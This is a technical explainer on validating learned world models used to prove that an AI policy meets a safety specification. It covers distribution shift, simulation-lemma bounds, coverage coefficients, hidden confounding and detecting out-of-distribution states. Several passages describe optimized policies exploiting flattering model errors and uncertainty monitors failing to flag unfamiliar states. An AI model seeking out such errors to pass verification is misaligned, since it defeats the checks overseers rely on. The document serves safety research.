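# Validating a learned world model for states a new policy will reach

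## Why a model that fits past data can fail for a new policy

A world model predicts how an environment will change when a system acts in it. Engineers use world models to plan robot movements, train driving software and test decisions before carrying them out. In AI safety research, a developer can also try to prove within the model that an AI system will follow a stated safety rule, but the proof applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Nobody can write an adequate model by hand for most complex environments, so developers fit one to records of past behavior. But the AI system being checked will usually behave differently from the people or programs that produced those records.

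Methods for checking learned world models lag behind their use. In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford University policy brief, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical deployment. They add that a flaw in a learned environment passes unnoticed into every system trained in it and every certification that relies on it.

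### States, actions and policies

The following terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn to act from rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. A *state* describes the situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. An *action* is one of the options available in that state. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. A stochastic *world model*, the kind needed here, gives the probability that the environment will move to each possible next state, for every pair of state and action. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which someone predicts or guarantees behavior.

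The probability of a whole sequence of states s and actions a is a product:

P(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, …) = d(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Here d is the probability of the starting state, π is the policy, and T gives the transition probabilities of the real environment, which the world model estimates. World models are attractive because changing the policy changes only the π factors, so an estimate of T made under one policy could in principle serve for any other. But the π factors also determine which states come up, and therefore which parts of T anyone could have observed.

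*Logged data*, or the logs, are the states, actions and outcomes recorded while earlier policies or people were acting. The policy (or mixture of policies) that produced them is the *behavior policy*. The *new policy* is the one someone now wants to verify. A policy's *occupancy* is the share of its steps spent at each state-action pair. Two policies in the same environment share T but can have very different occupancies.

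### What the proof covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines "guaranteed safe AI" as a family of approaches with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative assurance, ideally a proof that others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, but harm depends on the effects of those outputs. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

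The same paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a probabilistic causal model that machine learning generates and people can test against models from the scientific literature. Level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 uses no model and requires the specification to hold in all possible worlds. A model fitted only to logs starts near the bottom of this scale.

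Verifiers are rated on a scale from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. This scale is independent of the one for world models. The conclusion of a valid level 10 proof may be false in the real world if the proof is based on a level 1 model's probabilities, because verification does not check those probabilities against reality.

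Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and ask that the proof account for the model's uncertainty. In their simple example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe relative to the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 100 steps, that is about 90%. However, the verifier cannot supply ε, which must be established separately and must hold in the states that the verified policy visits.

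Their case against relying on tests alone also applies here. They argue that any empirical evaluation depends on test inputs resembling those in deployment, and that we should expect the inputs to shift because powerful AI creates new situations. A world model fitted to logs depends on a similar assumption, that the logged data resemble what the system will meet in deployment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions and describes them as still challenging to construct. Whether the whole program is feasible remains disputed.

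### A warehouse cart and two aisles

A small example isolates the problem. On each trip, a warehouse cart takes either a slow aisle or a fast one, and the trip ends in a delivery or a collision. The fast aisle is dangerous, but carts have rarely used it.

| | Slow aisle | Fast aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Trips in the log (10,000 in all) | 9,990 | 10 |
| Collisions in the log | 0 | 0 |
| Collision rate in the fitted model | 0 | 0 |
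| True collision rate | 0 | 5% |
| Share of the new policy's trips | 0 | 100% |

The fitted model uses the observed frequencies, so its collision rate is zero for both aisles. Optimizing for quick deliveries then produces a policy that always takes the fast aisle. The verifier correctly proves that this policy never collides in the model. But in the real warehouse, the cart collides on one trip in twenty, and the chance of at least one collision over 20 trips is about 64%.

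If 5% of fast trips end unsafely, ten in a row will still all end safely with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the log is unsurprising. Of the developer's 10,000 trips, only those ten are relevant to the new policy.

The model in the example fails even though the earlier choice of aisle was random. If dispatchers had instead sent carts down the fast aisle only when they could see that it was empty, the ten trips would also have shown the aisle only at its safest. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) points out that a predictor of observed behavior is not automatically a model of what happens when someone sets the action.

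### The held-out set comes from the wrong distribution

The usual way to check a model is to hold out part of the data, fit the model to the rest and score its predictions on the held-out part. If the developer holds out 2,000 of the cart's trips at random, about two will be fast. No trip in the log ended in a collision, so the model predicts every held-out trip correctly.

More data of the same kind would help very little. Another 10,000 trips under the behavior policy would contain about ten fast ones, again with roughly a 60% chance of no collision among them. Even with unlimited held-out data, a model that always predicts "no collision" would score 99.995%, because the held-out score averages accuracy over the behavior policy's occupancy. Averaged over the new policy's occupancy, the same model's accuracy is 95%.

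Levine and colleagues attribute the problem to standard machine learning's assumption that test data come from the same distribution as training data. A new policy is useful only if it acts differently from the old one, so predicting its results means answering a "what if" question, which necessarily breaks this assumption. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) make a similar point about world models in *Deep SPI*, where they note that logged data can establish only a model's average accuracy on that data.

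Experiments have shown this failure, though its severity varies. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), researchers trained a model on data from one policy, kept optimizing the policy, and measured the model's error on each intermediate version. The error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a related result for a simple balancing task, in which a model trained only on one policy's data did poorly on points spread across the whole state space.

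*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows this decay through a long training run. The researchers trained a language-model agent on ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science tasks, together with a world model that predicts the next observation. In one run they froze the world model at the start, and in others they kept updating it on the policy's latest steps. The frozen model's predictions grew less accurate as the policy changed. The researchers also used each model, with a learned estimate of the chance of success, to judge which of two actions was better. Late in training, among pairs with different real outcomes and the widest gaps in predicted success, the updated model favored the better action in 88–93% of cases and the frozen one in 53–64%, close to chance. The frozen model had only one run, so the size of the difference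 between the models is uncertain.

An average can also hide large differences in accuracy within one data set. In a household game, a world model from the same study exactly predicted 99.7% of held-out observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but 26% of those that revealed new objects. A policy that opens more cupboards would reveal new objects more often.

The breadth of the logs matters as well as their size. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained the same robot world model on two data sets. Both contained the same 200 expert demonstrations, plus 1,000 episodes that came from an early, more varied version of a policy in one set and from its final, narrower version in the other. On held-out episodes from the whole range of versions, the model trained on the more varied data had lower prediction error at every horizon on both tasks tested.

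A model can still be accurate where data are thin. *When to Trust Your Model* also reports that the effect of policy change weakened as the training set grew, because the models generalized better to nearby behavior. A model of the fast aisle might be right by luck, or because the two aisles are alike. But a verifier can't tell from the held-out score whether the model is right about the fast aisle, because the score would be the same if it were wrong.

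### Optimization seeks out the favorable errors

Optimizing a policy in a learned model tends to lead it to states where the model overestimates its performance. If the policy reached unfamiliar states at random instead, the model's errors there would be a mix of overestimates and underestimates. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, described the mechanism for controllers of physical systems such as helicopters. Where there is little data, the fitted model may greatly overestimate how well some actions perform, and a policy optimized in the model will then choose those actions. They consider this worst case likely in practice.

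If 1,000 warehouses like the one above each recorded ten fast cart trips, the binomial formula gives about 599 with no collision, 315 with exactly one, and 86 with two or more. Their fitted collision rates would be 0%, 10%, and 20% or higher, respectively. The average fitted rate across all the warehouses would be 5%, which is the true rate, so the fitting method has no bias.

Suppose an optimizer in each warehouse uses the fast aisle only if the model predicts a collision rate near zero. It sends carts there in the 599 warehouses where the model underestimates the rate and keeps them out of the 401 where the model overestimates it. The model therefore understates the collision rate by the full five percentage points wherever carts use the fast aisle. The overestimates do no damage, but nobody corrects them because no carts use the aisle in those warehouses.

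More options make this problem worse because a wider search is more likely to find a lucky record. If a warehouse has five fast aisles, each with a true failure rate of 5% and ten logged trips, the chance that at least one aisle has no logged failures rises to 99%.

Delgrange and colleagues give an example similar to the cart. Their behavior policy almost never takes a certain action, so the region that action leads to stays nearly unexplored and has almost no effect on the training loss. The fitted model assigns a reward of 20 to a state in that region where every real reward is negative, so the best policy in the model always takes the rare action. They propose changing the policy in small steps, where each update must multiply the probability of an action in a given state by less than two. Under that rule, raising the cart's share of fast trips from 0.1% to nearly 100% would take at least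 ten updates, and their method collects new data along the way. This keeps each policy close to its own data, but it doesn't help someone who receives a finished policy and an old log.

### What a successful validation would show

Validation for the cart would have to establish a bound of roughly this form: when carts take the fast aisle on every trip under deployment conditions, the real probability of a collision within the horizon exceeds the model's prediction by at most a stated amount. The method used to establish the bound must have at most a stated probability of error. The bound must apply to the new policy's occupancy, and it must rest on either fresh data or an analysis that accounts for an optimizer having used the model to choose the policy. Ten safe trips observed before that choice are far from enough to establish such a bound.

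The statement also concerns collisions, the quantity in the safety specification, and general predictive accuracy is a poor proxy for that quantity. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a paper on a software platform for world-model research, compared prediction errors for successful and failed plans under increasing shifts away from the training data. Errors grew with the shift, but at each level the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

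*Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. It constructs a two-step task in which an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities reverses which of two actions looks better, and another in which the transition error is as large as possible but every policy still gets its correct value. Choosing the wrong action in the first task loses little value, because the two actions differ in value by no more than the error. The practical lesson is only that a model shown to rank one pair of actions correctly may still misrank another pair, even in the same task.

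Validation therefore always applies to a particular use. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, a commentary on the Stanford brief, argues that whoever deploys the system must validate it before anyone trusts it. The commentary's questions include where the model stops being reliable, whether anyone has independently tested the transfer to reality, and who can stop the deployment if the evidence is inadequate.

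For someone who holds a log, a fitted model and a new policy, the work falls into this order:

1. Work out how far a small error on the logs can grow under the new policy, for which a formal bound exists.
2. Find out where the new policy leaves the logged data.
3. Where the logs do contain the new policy's choices, reweight them to estimate how that policy would fare, and compare the result with the model's prediction.
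4. Set an optimizer to search for behavior that the model rates too favorably, before deployment brings it to light.
5. Replace the model's guesses with deliberately unfavorable ones wherever data are thin, and repeat the proof.
6. Run the policy in limited real trials and compare the outcomes with predictions fixed in advance.
7. Collect more data where the remaining uncertainty matters most to the safety claim, under conditions in which a failure does little harm. New data usually mean a new model, and then some of the earlier steps come round again.
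8. State what the certificate covers and on what conditions, and monitor those conditions once the system is in use.

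## How much error carries over from the logs to the new policy

Whether a world model's errors invalidate a safety proof depends on how often the new policy encounters each error and how much that error changes the probability of harm, so one error can invalidate a proof that thousands of slight errors might not. The simulation identity is an exact formula that combines these two quantities, and the bounds available to a verifier follow from it.

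### The simulation identity

Suppose a verifier wants the probability that the new policy π causes harm within H steps. Once harm occurs, the current state and all later states count as harmed. As before, T is the true transition probabilities. Let T̂ be the model's transition probabilities, and let ĥ(s, k) be the model's probability of harm when the policy is in state s with k steps to go. Then ĥ(s, 0) is 1 if s is harmed and 0 otherwise.

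Imagine that the policy runs in the real environment for t steps and then in the model for the remaining H − t. Call the probability of harm in this mixed run G(t). G(0) is the model's prediction, because every step takes place in the model, and G(H) is the true probability. The gap between them is a sum of small changes:

G(H) − G(0) = [G(1) − G(0)] + [G(2) − G(1)] + … + [G(H) − G(H − 1)]

The runs behind G(t) and G(t + 1) differ in only one step. Both use the real environment before that step and the model after it. The step itself takes place in the model for G(t) and in reality for G(t + 1). If the policy takes action a in state s at that point, with k steps to go afterwards, replacing the model with reality changes the probability of harm by

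e(s, a) = Σ [T(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a)] · ĥ(s′, k), summed over all next states s′.

This is the model's one-step error, weighted by the harm that the model predicts from each next state. Averaging e over the pairs that the policy really visits, and adding up the steps, gives the identity:

true probability − predicted probability = H × (average of e over the new policy's real occupancy)

To check this with the warehouse cart, we treat each trip as one step and have the new policy make 20 trips through the fast aisle. The model predicts no collisions, so ĥ is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise, and e is 0.05 on every trip that begins without an earlier collision. The chance of no collision in the first t trips is 0.95ᵗ, so the sum is 0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95¹⁹), or about 64%. This equals the true collision probability, as it should when the predicted probability is zero.

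Errors that do not affect later harm add nothing to the sum. If the model misplaces a box that no cart ever passes, e is zero. Errors of opposite sign can also cancel, although an optimizer that favors flattering errors will tend to remove this benefit. (When someone only wants to know which of two policies is better, errors common to both cancel as well, which matters later for real trials.)

In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) prove the same identity for discounted rewards and call it standard. With discounting, each step has γ times the weight of the step before it, where γ is below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon.

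### From the identity to a bound

Nobody can evaluate the identity in advance, because it contains the true transition probabilities and the policy's real occupancy. A bound requires less. Let ε(s, a) be half the sum of the absolute differences between T and T̂ over all next states. This is the most by which the model can misstate the probability of any event at the next step. Since ĥ always lies between 0 and 1, the size of e is at most ε, and therefore

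|true probability − predicted probability| ≤ H × (average of ε over the new policy's occupancy).

In words, the error in a harm probability is at most the horizon times the average one-step error.

The identity also holds with the roles of model and reality swapped. Jamieson teaches this version in a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning. It follows the policy through the model and weights the errors by true future values. The same bound then holds with the policy's occupancy in the model, which a developer can find by simulation before any real trial. The developer must still establish how large ε is at the pairs the simulation visits.

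The original simulation lemma is much more demanding because it requires every transition probability in the model to be close to the true one, for every state and action. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an algorithm that explores an unknown environment. If the model meets this requirement, it predicts the value of any policy to within a chosen tolerance, including policies that an optimizer finds later. The number of times their algorithm must try each action in a state to reach this accuracy grows with the fourth power of the number of states and of the horizon, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 16. Logs from a behavior policy that avoids part of the environment cannot meet this requirement, however long they are.

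Later versions of the lemma assume that ε is below some limit at every state. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual bound is very loose for long horizons. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them without error, the usual bound on the error in a policy's value is γε/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05 this is 495, although no policy can have a value above 100. The bound is so loose because the standard proof adds another ε of misplaced probability at every step, and the total soon exceeds 1.

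Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions, meaning the probability that they have in common. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of it, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. Their bound on the value error is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or about 83 in the same example. It is the best possible bound. To prove this they use a system that stays in a good state forever, and a model of it that leaks into a bad state with probability ε per step. The cart has the same structure with the roles reversed, because the leak is in the real warehouse.

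The overlap argument also applies to harm. If the one-step error is at most ε at every state the policy can reach, the true and predicted probabilities of harm after H steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. This agrees with the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ in the example from Dalrymple and colleagues. For the cart, the bound is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, which equals the actual difference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight bound to derive a safe horizon for planning in a model.

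Logs provide average errors, and the tight formula does not hold for averages. Suppose a policy takes 20 steps, and the model is perfect on 19 of them but predicts certain safety on the other, when harm is certain. The average one-step error is 5%, the same as for the cart, but the error in the harm probability is 100%. A verifier who knows only the average therefore has to use the cruder product, H times the average.

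### The coverage coefficient

The bound needs the average error over the new policy's occupancy, whereas the logs reflect the behavior policy's. The coverage coefficient connects them. Write d_new and d_log for the two occupancies. For every pair in the logs,

d_new(s, a) · ε(s, a) = [d_new(s, a) / d_log(s, a)] · d_log(s, a) · ε(s, a).

Let C be the largest value that the ratio in brackets takes over all pairs. Replacing every ratio by C and summing over the pairs gives

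average error under the new policy ≤ C × average error on the logs.

The coverage coefficient C equals 1 when the two policies have the same occupancy, and it is infinite if the new policy visits any pair that the behavior policy never visits.

In the warehouse, the model's error is 0.05 in the fast aisle and zero in the slow one. Fast trips make up 0.1% of the log, so the average error on the log is 0.00005. The new policy takes the fast aisle on every trip, so the coefficient is 1 / 0.001, or 1,000. Multiplying the average error by this coefficient gives 0.05 per trip, which matches the model's actual error under the new policy. Over 20 trips, the true collision probability is 64%. The bound on the error in the collision probability is 20 × 0.05, or 100%, which is valid but useless because a probability can't be off by more than 100%.

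In practice the developer is worse off, because they don't know the figure 0.00005. Suppose a fresh log of 10,000 trips under the behavior policy again contains no collision. The developer can then be 95% confident only that the average error on such logs is below about 0.0003. Multiplying this by the coefficient gives a bound of about 30% per trip under the new policy. Analyzing only the ten fast trips gives a similar bound, about 26%, so the rest of the log adds almost nothing.

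To get a useful bound of 1% over 20 trips, the error per fast trip must be at most 0.05%. With a coefficient of 1,000, the average error on the logs must be at most one in two million. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about six million logged trips without a collision, of which about 6,000 would be fast. A developer who could deliberately send carts down the fast aisle would need only about 6,000 fast trips, all without a collision.

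Ross and Bagnell use the same coefficient to bound the performance of a policy optimized in a learned model. Their bound contains one coefficient for the optimized policy and another for the policy it is compared with, so showing that a policy is nearly the best available also requires logs that cover the alternatives. They show that the bound is tight. They also point out that ε can't be measured directly, because logs contain sampled outcomes and not the probabilities behind them. They instead use the excess log loss, a standard measure of how much worse the model's probabilities fit the outcomes than the true probabilities would. The average of ε is at most the square root of half this excess, so guaranteeing an average error of at most 1% requires an excess no larger than 0.0002.

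The coefficient can grow quickly with the number of steps a policy takes. Suppose the behavior policy picks between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and a certain state can be reached only by one particular sequence of 20 choices. A new policy that always makes those choices reaches the state about a million times as often. But if different routes lead back to the same states, the coefficient may stay small even over long horizons. If the data is spread evenly over all state-action pairs, the coefficient is at most the number of pairs, which is why Ross and Bagnell think uniform exploration is often the best choice for a single round of data collection. However, that number is still enormous in a large environment, and real systems rarely allow such exploration.

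Because the coefficient is a maximum, one rare pair can make it infinite even when the rest of the new policy's behavior is well covered. A verifier can avoid this by treating badly covered pairs separately. The one-step error at these pairs is at most 1, so if they make up a share u of the new policy's steps, they add at most H × u to the bound. With a horizon of H = 20 and u = 0.1%, that is two percentage points. The next section covers how to estimate u in practice.

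### Where the logs contain nothing

If the logs contain no data from the states the new policy will reach, developers cannot use them to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Suppose the warehouse log contained only slow trips. Two models could make identical predictions for the slow aisle, while one predicts a collision rate of zero in the fast aisle and the other predicts 100%. Both would assign the same probability to every outcome in the log, so no held-out score, statistical test or additional logging under the same policy could favor one over the other. Any fitted model will still predict a collision rate for the fast aisle, but that prediction will come from the model's design rather than from evidence.

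With very little coverage, the logs give only weak evidence for some models over others. If the true collision rate on fast trips were 20%, ten in a row would still be safe 11% of the time.

Logs of expert behavior often lack alternative actions, even in states that they cover well. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, so the logs pair each state with only one action. A predictor could ignore the action it receives and forecast what happens when the expert acts. It would have zero error on these logs but be useless for judging any other action. Zero training error on expert logs therefore does not establish that a model has captured the effects of actions.

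To test for this, Nam and colleagues built a benchmark that recombines familiar elements of four simulated tasks: moving between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block into position, inserting a peg, and moving a cube with a robot arm. They gave each task new goals but kept the physics unchanged, which produced eight variants in total. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to move around the T-shaped block instead of pushing it. They confirmed with statistical checks that each element, such as the agent's position or the action, stayed within the range of the training data, although many combinations of elements were rare in that data.

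They then tested models trained only on the original tasks. Five worked from images. Three received the true positions and angles directly, so poor vision can't explain their failures. The table shows the results for one of these three, a transformer. The error ratio is its prediction error over five environment steps relative to its error on the original task.

| Original task | Variant | Requires handling the object | Error ratio | Planning success, original → variant |
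|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | Follow a set route | No | 0.05 | 100% → 100% |
| Push block | Avoid the block | No | 1.2 | 93% → 100% |
| Push block | Stack on the target, reversed | Yes | 476 | 93% → 71% |
| Push block | Push away from the target | Yes | 52 | 93% → 81% |
| Insert peg | Avoid the peg | No | 1.5 | 74% → 92% |
| Insert peg | Extract the peg | Yes | 54 | 74% → 17% |
| Move cube | Move the arm only | No | 14 | 30% → 95% |
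| Move cube | Grasp diagonally | Yes | 940 | 30% → 19% |

Planning success held steady or improved whenever the new goal involved only free movement, and it declined whenever the agent had to handle an object. The largest ratios make the increase in error look bigger than it is, because the errors on the original tasks were tiny. One of the other models had a ratio below 1 on the diagonal grasp, but its error on the original task was already almost a thousand times larger. Planning success may also have declined partly because the new goals were harder.

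The results were less predictable with images. On the variant that requires only avoiding the block, one image-based model fell from 85% planning success to 27% and another from 74% to 11%, while a third model stayed at 85%. The third model had learned its representation partly by inferring which action was taken between two successive observations.

Nam and colleagues also looked for the shortcut directly by holding the state fixed, replacing the recorded action with others, and measuring how much one model's internal representation changed. The changes were smaller in regions where the expert's goal strongly constrained behavior, such as low arm positions, where vertical movements dominated. This is consistent with a model that partly ignores its action input, but they note that low sensitivity does not by itself mean that predictions are wrong.

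The benchmark shows that a verifier can't establish coverage by checking the range of each variable separately. A new policy can stay within every range in the logs and still spend most of its time at combinations of values that the logs barely contain.

### Hidden confounding

The analysis so far assumes that the recorded state includes every variable that affects both the choice of action and its outcome. Kearns and Singh list state observability as one of two important caveats to their results. If the recorded state omits such a variable, conclusions drawn from the logs can be wrong even with ample coverage.

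Suppose someone is in the fast aisle half the time. A cart that enters while someone is there has a 10% chance of a collision, and a cart that enters an empty aisle has none, so the average risk is 5%, as before. Dispatchers again send carts through the aisle only when they see that it is empty, and nobody records what they saw. Out of 10,000 trips, 5,000 use the fast aisle, and none ends in a collision.

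The new policy sends carts in without looking, and the true probability of at least one collision in 20 trips is 64%. Yet this log is excellent by every measure introduced above. The coverage coefficient is 2, and the average error on the logs is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The error per trip under the new policy should therefore be below 0.06%, which gives a bound of 1.2% over 20 trips.

The arithmetic is correct, but it estimates how often carts collide when a dispatcher has chosen the fast aisle, and the verifier needs to know how often they collide when the new policy chooses it. These probabilities differ because the dispatchers' choices depended on something that also affects whether carts collide. Statisticians call such a variable a confounder, or a hidden confounder if it is missing from the data. Logging more trips under the same dispatchers would make the estimate more precise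 but would not remove this error.

If the recorded state included whether the aisle was empty, the coverage coefficient would be infinite, because half of the new policy's trips would be fast trips through an occupied aisle and the log would contain none. In this sense, hidden confounding is a coverage gap in an unrecorded variable, so no calculation on the recorded variables can detect it.

The verifier therefore has to find out how the logged decisions were made. Logs of human decisions deserve the most suspicion, because people act on things they see but do not record. If a program made the decisions and the log contains all its inputs, including any random numbers, no unrecorded information can have influenced its choices. Randomizing some actions also keeps those actions from depending on unrecorded information. But neither measure covers hidden variables that build up over time. If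 every fast trip wears the brakes and nobody records the wear, a log with occasional fast trips will understate the risk to a cart that makes only fast trips.

### Assumptions that permit extrapolation

Every prediction about states outside the logs rests on an assumption about how those states relate to the logged ones. Engineers often extrapolate successfully, so the verifier should not reject such assumptions outright, but each one needs its own evidence.

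The mildest assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar states and actions have similar results. Suppose we know from the logs that the collision rate is at most 0.1% at 1 meter per second, and that it rises by no more than two percentage points for each additional 0.1 meters per second. Then at 1.5 meters per second it is at most 10.1%. Lobel and Parr mention earlier work that bounds how errors compound over many steps in smooth models. The limit on the rate of change is hard to establish, because outcomes may change more steeply outside the logs than within them, and contact between objects can alter the outcome abruptly. In the AnyGoal results, prediction deteriorated most at contact.

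Known physics allows predictions much further from the data. If a cart's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, slow trips are enough to estimate the one unknown constant, and the formula gives the distance at double the speed. The formula fails if brakes fade or loads shift at speeds missing from the logs. More generally, Ross and Bagnell call it a strong assumption that the true system belongs to the class of models being considered. They divide a model's average error on the logs into a part that shrinks as data accumulate and a part that remains because no model in the class fits exactly. The coverage coefficient multiplies both, so a small misfit in the formula may become a large error under the new policy.

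Causal structure reduces how much the logs must cover when each variable depends on only a few others. Five variables with ten possible values each have 100,000 combinations, but if the next value of each depends on only two of them, the logs need to cover just 100 combinations per variable, or 500 in total. Nam and colleagues prove that if the logs cover the relevant inputs of every separate mechanism, the model's errors on the individual mechanisms bound its error on new overall combinations. The proof assumes that the recorded state is complete, that the model has identified each mechanism correctly, and that the regime that applies, such as free movement, contact or grasping, can be identified at prediction time. They present this as one sufficient condition and do not claim that expert recordings alone can reveal the mechanisms.

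Developers can partly test all three assumptions with existing logs by holding out a whole region instead of a random sample. For instance, they could fit the model to trips below 0.8 meters per second and compare its predictions with the faster trips. Poor predictions would be strong evidence against extrapolating further. Good predictions would be weaker evidence in favor, since the held-out trips still cover only speeds the behavior policy used, and it may have avoided higher speeds because something changes there.

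## Finding out where the new policy leaves the data

To bound the error in a harm prediction, a verifier needs to know what share of the new policy's steps fall where the logs contain little or no data. The basic procedure is to run the new policy in the world model many times, collect the state-action pairs it visits, and compare them with the logged pairs. This is circular because it relies on the model being validated, which may wrongly predict that the policy stays among familiar states.

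In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model on images of a simulated car driving, but the images never showed it entering one of two dangerous areas. When they simulated a drive into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. Anyone comparing the predicted states with the logs would have found nothing unusual after the jump. They conclude that a detector should examine the state and action that go into each prediction, because the predicted state may look familiar even when it is wrong.

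*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in Dreamer, a widely used kind of system that learns policies inside a model of camera images. The model compresses each image into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers, and predicts the next one. In four simulated movement tasks, with five training runs each, the researchers started 50-step simulations from familiar and unfamiliar states, then carried out the same actions in the real task and compared body positions. The model's error grew from both kinds of starting state. But disagreement among several models, the usual warning signal, stayed low for familiar starts and quickly fell to the same low level for unfamiliar ones. The model also predicted rewards that were too high. The researchers suggest that its predictions drift back toward well-represented latent states, although their evidence for this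 mechanism is mostly visual.

Prediction errors can also make the states a policy reaches look less familiar than they are. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes image forecasts whose small errors compound until the predicted images no longer resemble the training data. A coverage check on those images would report a gap in the data, even though the real policy might never reach the states they show.

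### Breaking the circle

A simulation can miss an unfamiliar state only if the model gets an earlier step wrong. Suppose the verifier has shown that the model's one-step error is at most ε for every pair in some set, which we call the *known region*. Until a run leaves this region, simulation and reality differ only because of these errors. By the overlap argument from the previous section, the real and simulated probabilities of leaving within H steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ. For ε = 0.05% and H = 20, that is about one percentage point.

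So the simulated shares are trustworthy when someone has shown that the model is accurate throughout the known region, not just that its training data covers that region. This is possible in small discrete problems. For models that work from images, verifiers usually have only indirect signs of accuracy, and they need real data at more points in the procedure.

One option is to start each simulated run, or *rollout*, from a logged state and follow the new policy for only a few steps. *When to Trust Your Model* used short rollouts to train policies. Short rollouts give errors little time to build up, and they show which logged states lead the new policy to an unfamiliar action. However, the starting states still come from the behavior policy. If the new policy reaches a gap in the logged data only after ten unusual choices in a row, a five-step rollout from a logged state will not get there.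 Short rollouts also cannot show how often the new policy reaches the states where it departs from the logs.

The verifier can find this out without the model by doing a few real runs of the new policy. If none of 30 independent runs leaves the known region, the verifier can be 95% confident that the chance of leaving is below about 10% per run. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 such runs. Early runs need close supervision, and a run that a supervisor stops provides no evidence about later steps.

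Real runs also reveal errors that no simulation can. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement among models stayed low at every position and angle they checked, but the gap between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next real image rose as soon as the car entered the zone. This experiment changed the environment rather than the policy, but a verifier can compute the same gap for a new policy's first real runs.

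In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues use a related quantity called surprise, which measures how much a new observation changes the model's estimate of the current state. Surprise rose as they added more noise to sensor readings in simulated driving and navigation. They did not test policies that leave the training data, and computing surprise always requires a real observation. Both signals can also serve as alarms during operation.

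### Counting records

In a discrete environment, the verifier can count how often each state-action pair appears in the logs. The count needed depends on how much error is tolerable. If an aisle has n logged trips and no collisions, its true collision rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence, or roughly 3/n. Ten trips give the upper bound of 26% found earlier for the fast aisle, and about 300 trips give 1%.

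Each of these limits holds for one aisle at a time. To have 95% confidence in all the limits together, a warehouse with 50 aisles needs about 700 trips per aisle for a limit of 1%, and about 14,000 for a limit of 0.05%. The extra trips are worthwhile because limits that hold for every aisle at once also hold for whichever aisles an optimizer chose after seeing the log.

Estimating a whole set of transition probabilities takes more data than ruling out one frequent outcome. With ten possible next states, 22,500 independent records are enough to reduce the expected one-step error to 1%, and halving that error takes four times as many.

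Row counts overstate the amount of data when the rows depend on one another. A thousand rows in which a robot repeats one movement may contain little more information than a single row. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) used a robot log of 10,000 rows that came from only ten 20-second episodes, and counted them as 20 independent stretches of 400 steps.

Counting also stops working when states are continuous, because exact states almost never recur. The verifier then has to group similar states into bins. Wide bins may mix safe and dangerous conditions, but if the bins are narrow, most of them will be empty.

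### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

A classifier can compare continuous states without bins. The verifier mixes equal numbers of logged pairs and new-policy pairs and trains a classifier to estimate the probability p(s, a) that a pair came from the new policy. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the result is

p(s, a) = d_new(s, a) / [d_new(s, a) + d_log(s, a)],

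where d_new and d_log are the two occupancies. Rearranging gives the density ratio:

d_new(s, a) / d_log(s, a) = p(s, a) / [1 − p(s, a)].

The coverage coefficient is the largest value of this ratio. The warehouse cart's coefficient of 1,000 corresponds to a p of about 0.999 for fast trips.

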